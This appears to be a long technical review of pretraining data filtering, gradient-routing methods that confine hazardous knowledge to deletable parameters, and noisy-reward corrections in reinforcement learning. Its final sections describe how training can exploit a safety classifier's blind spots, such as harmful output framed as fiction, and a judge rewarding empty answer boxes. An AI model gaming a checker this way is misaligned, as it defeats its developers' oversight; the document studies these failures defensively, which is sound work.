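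Glarou and Jaggi's document filter was a stronger baseline because they set it to catch nearly every medical document, whereas Rathi and Radford used the threshold with the best F1. Some of token filtering's advantage may therefore come from comparing it with a document filter that was too lenient. Glarou and Jaggi's biology results also give the earlier comparison little support. At 1.03 billion parameters, token removal raised the loss on medical answers by 3.04 and on biology answers by 1.01, while the document filter raised them by 1.27 and 0.44, so both methods damaged medicine about three times as much as biology. These results don't refute the earlier comparison, because Glarou and Jaggi did not match the two filters for medical loss.

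### Adding errors to the labels

To find out how much label quality matters, Rathi and Radford took the verdicts of their best token classifier and flipped each one at random with probability $r$. That classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. A flip turns a right label wrong and a wrong label right, so the overall error rate is

$$0.89\,r + 0.11\,(1-r) = 0.11 + 0.78\,r$$

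Flipping one label in ten raises it from 11% to about 19%. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level.

Filtering got much worse as the error rate rose. The compute slowdown on medicine fell as a power law in the error rate, so the first few extra errors did the most harm. This is what one would expect if misses are the main problem, because when few medical tokens get through, a few more are a large proportional increase.

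Randomly flipping labels is an imperfect way to simulate a bad classifier. Random flips let through a little of every medical subject, while a real classifier's misses tend to cluster in certain kinds of text. Random flips also affect the most obvious medical words as often as the borderline ones, although a real classifier seldom misses the obvious ones.

### Lowering the threshold

Rathi and Radford propose lowering the threshold until the classifier misses almost nothing, and accepting many false positives. Take a hypothetical corpus of a billion tokens, 20% of them medical. A classifier with 90% recall and a 3% false-positive rate misses 20 million medical tokens and wrongly flags 24 million others. Suppose a lower threshold gives 99.5% recall and a 38% false-positive rate. The classifier then misses only 1 million medical tokens, but it flags about half the corpus and leaves 62% of the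 harmless text for training. The exchange is worthwhile if a large enough model can learn biology from that 62%.

They tested this by training models with loss masking at a range of thresholds. With stricter filters, larger models came closer to the goal of predicting medical text poorly and other text well. But strict filtering also made models worse at everything, including the subjects they were supposed to keep, and only more training compute made up for that. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who lowers the threshold therefore gets a less capable model overall.

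These runs used the best classifier at every threshold. Rathi and Radford conclude that even bad classifiers can make good filters, but they did not lower a degraded classifier's threshold and measure how much of the lost effect came back. The closest test compares successive versions of their classifier, each set to flag exactly 20% of tokens, and the better versions still made better filters. A low threshold probably recovers some of the effect lost with a weak classifier, but how much is unknown.

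The argument also depends on having plenty of text. A 521-million-parameter model trained at the usual ratio of tokens to parameters needs about 10 billion tokens, and FineWeb-Edu has far more than that. Mohri and colleagues, whose work on quality filters appears in the previous section, studied the opposite situation, where compute is plentiful and text is scarce. Discarding a third of the harmless text would hurt the model much more in that situation. The loss would also be uneven, since a medical classifier's false positives are mostly biology text.

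Glarou and Jaggi show how the best threshold depends on what happens to the flagged text. They used one document classifier at two thresholds. For deletion, they chose a threshold with 99% recall and 45% precision, because the threshold with the best F1 would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. Every 50 training steps, they also adjusted the model to predict some of the deleted documents worse, and for this they chose a threshold with 94% precision and 51% recall. A wrong flag in the deletion step removes one useful document, but in the other step it trains the model against useful knowledge. With both steps, their largest model needed about 20 times as much medical text to recover as with deletion alone.

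### Learning from weak labels

The labels used to train the classifier can also be wrong. For many subjects, nobody has an autoencoder with suitable features, so Rathi and Radford tried cruder labels. They had Claude Sonnet 4, a large language model, judge whole sentences or documents, and gave every token the label of its sentence or document. About half of the tokens in a medical document are not medical, so many of these labels were wrong. Token classifiers trained on them did only slightly worse when tested against the autoencoder's labels. These classifiers were also slightly worse as filters, and the gap widened as the models trained on the filtered data grew.

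In a second experiment, Rathi and Radford trained weak probes on a pair of 13-million-parameter language models and used them to label new data. They then trained a stronger probe, built on the 224-million-parameter models, on those labels alone. The stronger probe did better than the weak ones on tokens but consistently worse on documents.

A student can beat its teacher when the teacher's errors are close to random. Suppose an item with features $x$ is medical with probability $p(x)$, and the teacher flips each label with probability $r$, whatever the item is. The chance that the student sees the label "medical" is

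$$r + (1-2r)\,p(x)$$

For any $r$ below one half, this is above one half exactly when $p(x)$ is. With enough examples, the student finds the correct boundary even though many of its labels are wrong. If the teacher instead consistently mislabels one kind of item, the student learns that mistake.

Rathi and Radford do not explain why documents behaved differently, so the two explanations here are guesses. The student learned from about 4 million labelled tokens but only some 64,000 labelled documents, so document errors may have had less chance to average out. A teacher's errors on documents may also be more systematic. A word appears in many contexts, and the teacher may get it right in most of them, whereas an article about hospital budgets looks medical from beginning to end.

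The same arithmetic suggests why random flips did so much damage in the earlier experiment, where the filter used the wrong labels directly and every missed token became training text. In this experiment, a second round of training averaged out some of the errors before filtering. A developer with noisy labels is better off training a classifier on them than filtering with them directly.

### Refusing questions about a filtered subject

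The dispute over toxic text in the previous section raises the worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about something it has never seen. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned the task badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

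They suggest that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. This fits the results of a further test, in which small models trained on token-filtered text separated medical from non-medical text about as well as an unfiltered model did, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. So a filtered model can refuse a whole subject but will struggle to refuse only part of it.

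Lee, Han and Yun (2026) examined that harder case in *Mark, Don't Erase* and argued for keeping the hazardous knowledge in the model. They continued pretraining existing models on biology text, with a special marker before hazardous sentences. They then trained the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. On a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 17.9% on hazardous biology questions and from 79.7% to 74.2% on general and ordinary biology questions. Refusal training alone cut accuracy on the hazardous questions to 1.9%, but it also cut accuracy on the other questions to 47.9% because the model refused harmless virology questions as well.

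When Lee and colleagues varied how many of the marked answers were correct, the models with more knowledge of hazardous biology were also better at refusing only the hazardous questions (a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs). This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's result, since their experiment separates medicine from everything else, while Lee and colleagues' separates two kinds of virology. The marker only protects a model that stays on the developer's servers, because anyone who has the weights also has the hazardous knowledge.

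### Larger models and harder subjects

Medicine is a convenient field for testing because it has its own vocabulary. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills overlap closely, as they do in attacking and defending computer systems. In that field, a low threshold would flag much of what the developer wants to keep.

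Filtering became more effective as models grew, up to the largest tested here, which had 1.8 billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in protein sequence models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on data with viral proteins removed. Undoing the effect of filtering in the largest of these models still cost only about $80 in computing time.

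Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, and a miss rate that is harmless at 1.8 billion parameters would then be too high at a larger size. Good labels may also become harder to get. The labelling models in these experiments were far more capable than the models trained on the filtered text, but a developer training the most capable model yet has no such labeller. Rathi and Radford leave open how much compute it takes to label data well enough for a model of a given size.

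## Confining flagged knowledge to removable parameters

With document or token filtering, a model learns from any harmful text the classifier misses as it would from any other text. A developer can instead train on everything, let flagged text update only a small reserved set of parameters, and delete those parameters when training ends. The reserved parameters also absorb much of what the model learns from the missed text, so deleting them reduces the damage from the classifier's misses.

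Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the technique in *Gradient Routing*, and Shilov and colleagues refined it as Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Both groups call the text whose knowledge should be removed *forget data* and the rest *retain data*.

### Three groups of text

In ordinary training, the gradient of the loss gives the direction to move each parameter so that the model predicts the current text better. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by weights that depend on the text. A parameter whose gradient is multiplied by zero still helps to predict the text but is not updated on it.

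SGTM reserves a few parameters in every layer of the model. In the smaller of its two main experiments, these belong to 1 of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and to 64 of the 2,048 units in the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Call the reserved parameters $\theta_f$ and the ordinary ones $\theta_r$. The classifier's verdict puts each text in one of three groups:

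| Verdict | Parameters used to predict the text | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently flagged | $\theta_f$ and $\theta_r$ | $\theta_f$ only |
| Uncertain | $\theta_f$ and $\theta_r$ | $\theta_f$ and $\theta_r$ |
| Confidently safe | $\theta_r$ only, with $\theta_f$ set to zero | $\theta_r$ only |

After training, the developer permanently sets $\theta_f$ to zero. Training on the confidently safe group prepares the model for this, because the model learns to predict that text without the reserved parameters.

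The effect of missing a harmful text depends on which group the classifier puts it in. A harmful text in the uncertain group can still update the reserved parameters. One wrongly placed in the confidently safe group updates only the ordinary parameters, so deleting the reserved ones doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The safe group therefore needs a much stricter threshold than the flagged group. The safe group can also be small. Shilov and colleagues put 25% of the retain data in it in one experiment and 10% in the other, and treated the rest as uncertain.

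The two methods also block learning at different points. Cloud and colleagues stop the gradient at the outputs of chosen units, which also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers. SGTM computes all gradients and then discards those for the protected parameters, which disturbs training less. It also masks every layer, whereas Cloud and colleagues' method let forget data update some layers freely.

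### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues call the effect on text the classifier missed *absorption* and propose a three-step explanation. Training on flagged text first builds features in the reserved parameters that are useful across a whole subject. Those features then help the model predict missed text on the same subject. Because the model already predicts that text fairly well, training on it changes the ordinary parameters little.

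Suppose a toy model predicts some fact with strength $a+b$, where $a$ is an ordinary parameter and $b$ is a removable one. The correct strength is 1 and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a-b)^2$. Flagged texts update only $b$ and raise it to 0.9. A text the classifier missed then updates both parameters, and because their gradients are equal, each closes half of the remaining gap of 0.1. Deleting $b$ therefore leaves a strength of only 0.05. If the developer had deleted the flagged texts instead, the missed text would have raised $a$ to 1. A text missed early, before $b$ has grown, raises $a$ much more than one missed later.

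Several experiments by Cloud and colleagues fit this account. In one, they trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed only the gradients for the word "California" to a single dimension of its internal activations. Afterwards, the words most strongly associated with that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", whose gradients they had not routed.

Another experiment used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The aim was to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the total. The labels of some of these stories were hidden, and those stories were treated as data to retain. Whenever labels were missing, routing followed by deletion removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best. Routing also made the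 model worse at the other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed.

The same experiment included DEMix, an earlier design that gives each subject its own module and uses only one module per layer for any text. DEMix showed no absorption. A missed forest story went through the module for ordinary stories, so the forest module could not help predict it and the ordinary module had to learn it. This result supports the second step of the explanation.

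Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They trained a model with SGTM on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget data. They then gave it new stories in both languages, without masking, and computed the relative gradient norm $\lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert / \lVert\theta\rVert$ (the size of the gradient divided by the size of the parameters) for each story, separately for the reserved and ordinary parameters. For Spanish stories the norm was larger in the reserved parameters than in the ordinary ones, and the reverse was true for English stories. The reserved parameters also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English.

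However, the ordinary parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, only slightly larger from English. If they had little left to learn from Spanish, we would expect the Spanish updates to be clearly smaller. Shilov and colleagues suggest that an update's direction matters as well as its size, and leave that for later work. Their test model had also trained with correct labels throughout, so the measurement is good evidence that unlabelled text mostly updates parameters already specialised in its subject, but weaker evidence about how parameters specialise when many labels are missing.

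### Removing Spanish

The bilingual experiment measures how much a model still learns from text the classifier misses. Shilov and colleagues trained 64-million-parameter models on 466 million tokens of English children's stories and a 718-million-token Spanish translation. They moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the uncertain group to simulate the classifier's misses.

At every miss rate above zero, SGTM left the model worse at Spanish than filtering did. With 1% of the Spanish stories missed, it came close to the result of a perfect filter. SGTM also left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did, at about the level the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

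To put a number on what gets through, they define *leakage*. They first trained ordinary models on all of the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, which shows how Spanish loss depends on the amount of Spanish in the training text. For a model trained with SGTM, they then looked up the amount of Spanish that gives an ordinary model the same loss:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{Spanish tokens the classifier missed}}$$

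When 20% of the Spanish stories went unflagged, the model trained on 144 million unflagged Spanish tokens, but its Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is 0.965/144, or about 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, since the model learns from everything the filter misses. To match this result, a filter would need a recall of about 99.87% instead of 80%, missing only 965,000 of the 718 million Spanish tokens.

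The 0.7% figure is probably too low. Deleting parameters can make a model give far too small a probability to some words, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in their other comparisons by fitting one adjustment per vocabulary item, but they left the correction out of the leakage measurements to simplify the comparison across model sizes.

Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% for miss rates up to 40%. The researchers contrast this with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of harmful documents needed to poison a model hardly changed with model size. But leakage is a share, and the largest model trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so the absolute amount of leaked Spanish shrinks only if leakage falls by more than a factor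 of about eight.

Spanish is also an easy case because it has its own vocabulary and the missed stories were a random sample, so they closely resembled the flagged ones. A real classifier's misses tend to cluster in certain kinds of text. The reserved parameters may have learned little that helps predict those texts, and the ordinary parameters would then have to learn them.

### Removing biology

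The second experiment used the Wikipedia models from the section on deletion. Its labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, with no added errors, and marked 3.7% of the tokens as biology. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with the two filters already described, a weak one that removed only biology and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. All models trained for the same number of steps.

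Each loss was converted into a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with 95% less compute. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one elsewhere.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | -10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | -15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

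On biology, the model trained with SGTM did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1% of the compute, while the filtered models did as well as one trained with 4% or 5%. The 1% figure is an extrapolation, because the smallest model used to convert performance into compute was trained with almost 2% of the full compute.

The SGTM model had less general knowledge than an unfiltered model, a loss the paper equates to 5% of the original compute in one place and 6% in another. The filtered models had more than the unfiltered model because they used the compute saved on biology to train on other articles. With the weak filter, general knowledge was worth 110% of the original compute, compared with 95% for SGTM.

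Shilov and colleagues claim that SGTM offers a better trade-off because its biology loss was higher at any given loss on retained text. Their plots support this, but they compare a finished SGTM model with filtered models stopped partway through training. A developer with a fixed budget who is satisfied with the weak filter's 95% would still get a better general model by filtering.

The middle column of the table shows another drawback. The weak filter and SGTM flagged the same articles, yet SGTM did far more damage to the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. Shilov and colleagues see this as a strength, since the model learned less biology from those articles while keeping more of their other content than the strict filter allowed. Absorption would also explain the damage. Reserved parameters that have specialised in biology help to predict a medical article, so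 they take up part of what the model learns from it, whether or not the developer wants that part there. The same thing happened in the California experiment, where the reserved parameters also took up knowledge of Oregon, which had not been targeted.

Results depend heavily on where the masks go. On the same task, Cloud and colleagues' original masks produced a model about as good as one trained with the weak filter for a fifth as long. The choice of subject seems to matter less, since Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison with articles on military matters and found a similar pattern.

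### Relearning biology

A high loss could mean that the model still has the knowledge but cannot express it. The relearning test from the section on deletion also checks for this. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter of each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched the unfiltered model's.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains a finished model so that harmful text pushes its internal activations toward a random direction, while activations on other text stay as they were. It did worst in that test. The RMU model caught up after 50 steps, while the SGTM model needed 350, as many as the strictly filtered one.

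Those 350 steps used about two-thirds as many biology tokens as the whole collection contains, which suggests that the model had to relearn much of the subject. The absolute number doesn't carry over to other experiments. Glarou and Jaggi undid document filtering in a model four times as large using about a thousandth as much text, so comparing methods within one study is more informative.

SGTM might also relearn slowly just because it leaves a slightly worse model. To test this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss roughly matched SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long to relearn as the weak filter. Its biology loss fell faster at first, a sign that deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

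### Wrong flags and the threshold

When the classifier flags a harmless text, SGTM stores what the model learns from it in the reserved parameters and then deletes that knowledge. A false positive therefore removes about as much knowledge as it does under filtering, and it also wastes the compute used to train on that text.

Shilov and colleagues varied both error rates across their full range in the bilingual setting by moving some English stories into the flagged group and some Spanish stories out of it. SGTM had higher English loss than filtering over most of this range, but the gap narrowed as the classifier became less accurate. On Spanish, filtering matched SGTM only when recall was perfect, and SGTM's advantage was especially large at recalls between 40% and 80%. In every run, the confidently safe group contained only correctly labelled English, so these results don't cover Spanish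 stories misclassified as confidently safe, which absorption cannot help with.

This reverses the advice for deletion, which was to set a low threshold. The first section treated a miss as 100 times as bad as a wrong flag, which put the threshold at about a 1% chance of harm. If leakage leaves a miss with only 0.7% of its earlier harm, a miss is 0.7 times as bad as a wrong flag, and the threshold rises to 1/1.7, or about 60%. A developer using SGTM could then flag only the text that is probably harmful and leave the doubtful cases in the uncertain group.

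The calculation assumes that the leakage figure is accurate, that harm is proportional to leakage, and that the flagged group stays large and varied enough for the reserved parameters to specialise. The simulated errors were also random, whereas a higher threshold moves borderline texts out of the flagged group. The harmful texts among these are the least typical, and probably the hardest for the reserved parameters to absorb.

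### Larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters using a related method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM adds a small removable module to each layer for each sensitive subject. The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Text on one of these subjects always updates that subject's module, and in the main experiments it also updates the ordinary parameters half of the time.

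With correct labels, GRAM performed about as well as filtering at every size. Its main benefit in that case is that it needs fewer training runs. A single run produces a model whose knowledge of each subject the developer can switch on or off separately, while filtering would need a new run for each combination.

To test missing labels, Roland and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models with half of the labels removed. Filtering treated the unlabelled text as ordinary text, while GRAM trained all of its parameters on it, as SGTM does with uncertain text. On the four subjects, the filtered model had the same loss as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training. GRAM with its modules deleted had the same loss as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through. On ordinary text, the figures were 99% for filtering and 96% for GRAM.

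This is the best evidence so far that the advantage over filtering survives in larger models and on realistic subjects, though the effect is much smaller than in the bilingual result. A model that predicts virology papers as well as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through its training has kept a good deal, although some of that is general skill with scientific English. Roland and colleagues also had to shrink the modules from 10% to 1.25% of the width of the main network's layers to get a good result with missing labels. They attribute the advantage to absorption but did not test that directly. They removed the labels at random, and they list label errors that depend on the content of the text as an open question.

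According to the summary, larger models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts on a deleted subject but were still better at it than smaller models. A large model with its virology module removed could still be better at virology than a small model trained on everything.

Strong isolation also conflicts with keeping a full version for trusted users. The SGTM model of Shilov and colleagues had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even before deletion, so it was never a good biology model. Looser masks cut this penalty to 30%, but they also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%, below that of either filter. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

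### Tests of hazardous knowledge

The experiments with SGTM and GRAM measure loss, an indirect measure of whether a model can help someone do harm. Shilov and colleagues used models too small to give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP. They also expect that someone could supply the missing information in a prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with filtered models.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the routing idea to finished mixture-of-experts models with roughly 26 to 35 billion parameters. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer, trains only those on hazardous text and only the original experts on general text, deletes the new experts, and then applies a light round of RMU. In one model, Qwen3.5,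 accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%, and the MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%.

Deleting the experts produced only part of this effect. In Intern-S2, another of the models, deletion lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step then lowered it to 29.6%. A finished model already has hazardous knowledge throughout its parameters, including those REX leaves frozen, so routing has to move knowledge that SGTM would have directed to the removable parameters from the start. REX shows that removable parameters can hold real hazardous knowledge in a large model. But because its training text came in only two groups, hazardous and general, it does not test how well these parameters absorb text that a classifier missed.

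Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX, and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone. But they put the extra experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so that the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that returned. This helps a developer who continues training before release, but someone who downloads and retrains the public version won't have those experts and may recover more of that knowledge.

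## Correcting a training reward for the checker's error rates

In reinforcement learning, a classifier's verdicts influence what the model writes next, whereas a pretraining corpus stays the same even if the classifier mislabels it. In a simple version, the model answers a question several times, and an automatic checker rewards each answer it accepts. A developer who knows how often the checker accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones can adjust the reward to correct for these errors on average.

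Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two such adjustments in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, using checkers that grade answers to maths problems. The same arithmetic applies when the checker is a safety classifier that gives yes-or-no verdicts, although the assumptions behind it are harder to satisfy for a safety classifier.

Both adjustments come from older work on training classifiers on mislabeled data, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan and colleagues, 2013) and *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini and colleagues, 2017). *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) had already applied this approach to reinforcement learning.

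### The backward correction

Let $R^*$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $\tilde{R}$ be the checker's verdict, 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. Two error rates describe the checker:

- $\rho_0$ is the probability that it accepts a wrong answer.
- $\rho_1$ is the probability that it rejects a right answer.

With a safety classifier, harmful outputs take the place of wrong answers, so $\rho_0$ is the miss rate and $\rho_1$ is the false-positive rate. Cai and colleagues use "false positive" for the opposite error, a wrong answer that the checker accepts.

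A right answer earns $1-\rho_1$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho_0$. One formula covers both:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid R^*] = (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,R^* + \rho_0$$

The errors narrow the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$, and they give wrong answers some reward. The *backward correction* reverses both effects:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R}-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

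With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, the corrected reward is $0.9/0.7 = 1.286$ for an acceptance and $-0.1/0.7 = -0.143$ for a rejection. The checker accepts 80% of right answers, so a right answer receives $0.8 \times 1.286 - 0.2 \times 0.143 = 1$ on average. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so a wrong answer receives $0.1 \times 1.286 - 0.9 \times 0.143 = 0$ on average.

The correction makes individual rewards more variable. Dividing by 0.7 roughly doubles their variance. If both error rates were 40%, the divisor would be 0.2 and the variance would increase 25-fold. If the two rates add up to 1, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so no correction can recover the difference between them.

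### The forward correction

The second adjustment depends on how the model learns. For each answer, let $G$ be the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that answer more likely. A basic policy-gradient method multiplies $G$ by the answer's reward and averages the result over many answers. The average of $G$ alone is zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers must still add up to 1. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore makes no difference on average, and the formula for the noisy reward gives

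$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R}\,G] = (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,\mathbb{E}[R^* G]$$

So even the uncorrected verdicts move the model in the right direction on average, as long as the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. The errors shorten the average step, by 30% in the example, and add random variation.

The *forward correction* multiplies $G$ by $\rho_1$ for an accepted answer and by $\rho_1 - 1$ for a rejected one. With $\rho_1 = 0.2$, these weights are 0.2 and -0.8. A right answer gets an average weight of $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, and a wrong one gets $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$. Training therefore makes right answers more likely by making wrong ones less likely.

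The developer needs to know only $\rho_1$, since $\rho_0$ affects the size of the average step but not its direction. The forward correction also avoids dividing by a number that may be small, so it is less sensitive to a bad estimate.

### Why group normalisation cancels a correction

Cai and colleagues trained their models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method that compares several answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

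Suppose the checker accepts two of eight answers. The raw rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so GRPO gives each accepted answer a weight of 1.73 and each rejected one -0.58. The backward-corrected rewards have a mean of 0.214 and a standard deviation of 0.619, which lead to the same weights. Normalisation undoes either correction, because each one only multiplies the verdict by a positive number and adds a constant.

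Cai and colleagues therefore do not divide by the group's standard deviation. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing scale. For the forward correction, they use the two weights without subtracting a group average.

It is therefore unclear how much the corrections themselves contribute. Subtracting the other answers' average cancels $\rho_0$ from the numerator of the backward formula, leaving the raw comparison multiplied by a constant. The only other difference from ordinary GRPO is that the division is left out, and a developer could do that without knowing either error rate.

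The division may do harm when verdicts are noisy, because it gives extra weight to unusual ones. If the checker accepts only one of eight answers, that acceptance gets a weight of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each acceptance when it accepts four. If a question is so hard that all eight answers are wrong, any acceptance is a mistake, and with $\rho_0 = 0.1$ there is a 57% chance of at least one. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train on raw verdicts without the division, which is not among the five conditions compared in the experiments with synthetic noise.

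### Estimating the error rate from appeals

To estimate $\rho_1$ during training, Cai and colleagues send a random 10% of the rejected answers to a second checker, a small language model called TinyV. They call this an appeal. Dividing the number of overturned rejections by 0.1 gives an estimate of the total number of wrong rejections, $W$. If the first checker accepted $A$ answers, and nearly all of those are right, then

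$$\hat{\rho}_1 = \frac{W}{W + A}$$

For example, suppose the first checker accepts 300 answers and rejects 700. Of the 70 appealed answers, TinyV accepts 10. That suggests 100 wrong rejections in total, so $\hat{\rho}_1 = 100/400$, or 25%. The training run blends each new estimate with the previous ones, because the error rate can change as the model's answers change.

TinyV makes mistakes too. If it also accepts three wrong answers among the 70, the estimate rises to 130/430, or 30%. The forward correction should tolerate an error of this size. In a test with a true $\rho_1$ of 0.2, its results changed little when Cai and colleagues gave it estimates between 0.1 and 0.3. The backward correction did worse when they overestimated the error rates, because its divisor was then too small.

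### Results on mathematics

The experiments used four language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and six mathematics benchmarks, including problems from school competitions. In the tests with synthetic noise, the researchers flipped correct verdicts at random, at rates $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$. Both corrections beat uncorrected training and did almost as well as training with correct verdicts.

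Noise also damaged abilities unrelated to mathematics. Training without a correction lowered the MMLU score of Llama-3.2-3B, one of the four models, from 60.7% to 50.0%. With either correction, the score stayed at about 61%.

Cai and colleagues also tested noise that depended on an answer's format. The checker rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, and it accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. The model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an average score of 20.3% before training. Its score was 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% after training with the backward correction, and 31.9% with the forward correction. These results are encouraging, but only the rate of wrong rejections varied between formats. In safety training, the greater danger is a kind of harmful output that the classifier regularly accepts, and this test had no equivalent.

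For real noise, they used a rule-based checker that reads the final answer. Its errors are mostly wrong rejections. For instance, it rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was the equal fraction 448/15625. The table gives the average share of problems that each model solved in a single attempt:

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
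|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Language-model judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Rule-based checker with appeals | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| Appeals and forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

Combining the forward correction with appeals raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. Appeals without the correction lowered the score for three of the four models. When each model had eight attempts per problem, the combination did better than the rule-based checker for two models and slightly worse for the other two, so the benefit with real noise is modest.

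The language-model judge was the worst training reward for all four models, and it left Llama-3.2-3B worse than before training. On 500 answers from the largest model, a language-model checker accepted 168 wrong ones, while the rule-based checker accepted none. One of the 168 was a long series of empty answer boxes, so a model that learned to write empty boxes could earn reward from such a judge without solving anything. Cai and colleagues don't show that their models learned to do this, but it would explain the low scores.

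### When training finds the classifier's blind spots

The corrections assume that the checker accepts all kinds of wrong answers at the same rate. If it accepts some kinds more often than others, training favours those kinds, as described in the first section.

Suppose a model writes one in ten of its harmful outputs as fiction, and a safety classifier accepts all of these and rejects every other harmful output. The classifier's average miss rate is 10%, as in the earlier example, and its false-positive rate is still 20%. After the backward correction, a harmless output receives an average reward of 1, harmful fiction always receives 1.286, and any other harmful output receives -0.143. Harmful fiction therefore has the highest average reward. The correction can't change this ranking, because it only multiplies every verdict by the same positive number and adds a constant.

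As the model shifts to harmful fiction, the true miss rate rises from 10% towards 100%. Regularly re-estimating the error rates would reveal the problem but not fix it. When the miss rate reaches 80%, the two error rates add up to 100% and the backward formula divides by zero.

Cai and colleagues give a general expression for the bias. If $w$ is the weight that the forward correction gives an answer, then

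$$\mathbb{E}[wG \mid R^*] = \mathbb{E}[w \mid R^*]\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid R^*] + \mathrm{Cov}(w, G \mid R^*)$$

The corrections account for the first term. The covariance is zero if errors are unrelated to content, but it can be large if some superficial feature affects both the checker's verdict and how likely the model is to write the answer. In that case, Cai and colleagues recommend strengthening the checker or estimating how its reliability varies between answers.

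Appeals also measure false positives, which matter less than misses in a safety setting. In the worked example from the first section, reviewing the 296 flagged items would reveal 198 harmless ones and give the correct false-positive rate of 2%. Estimating the miss rate means reviewing the items that passed, and only 2 of those 9,704 are harmful. A reviewer would have to check about 4,850 items for each miss found, and repeat the review as the model changed.

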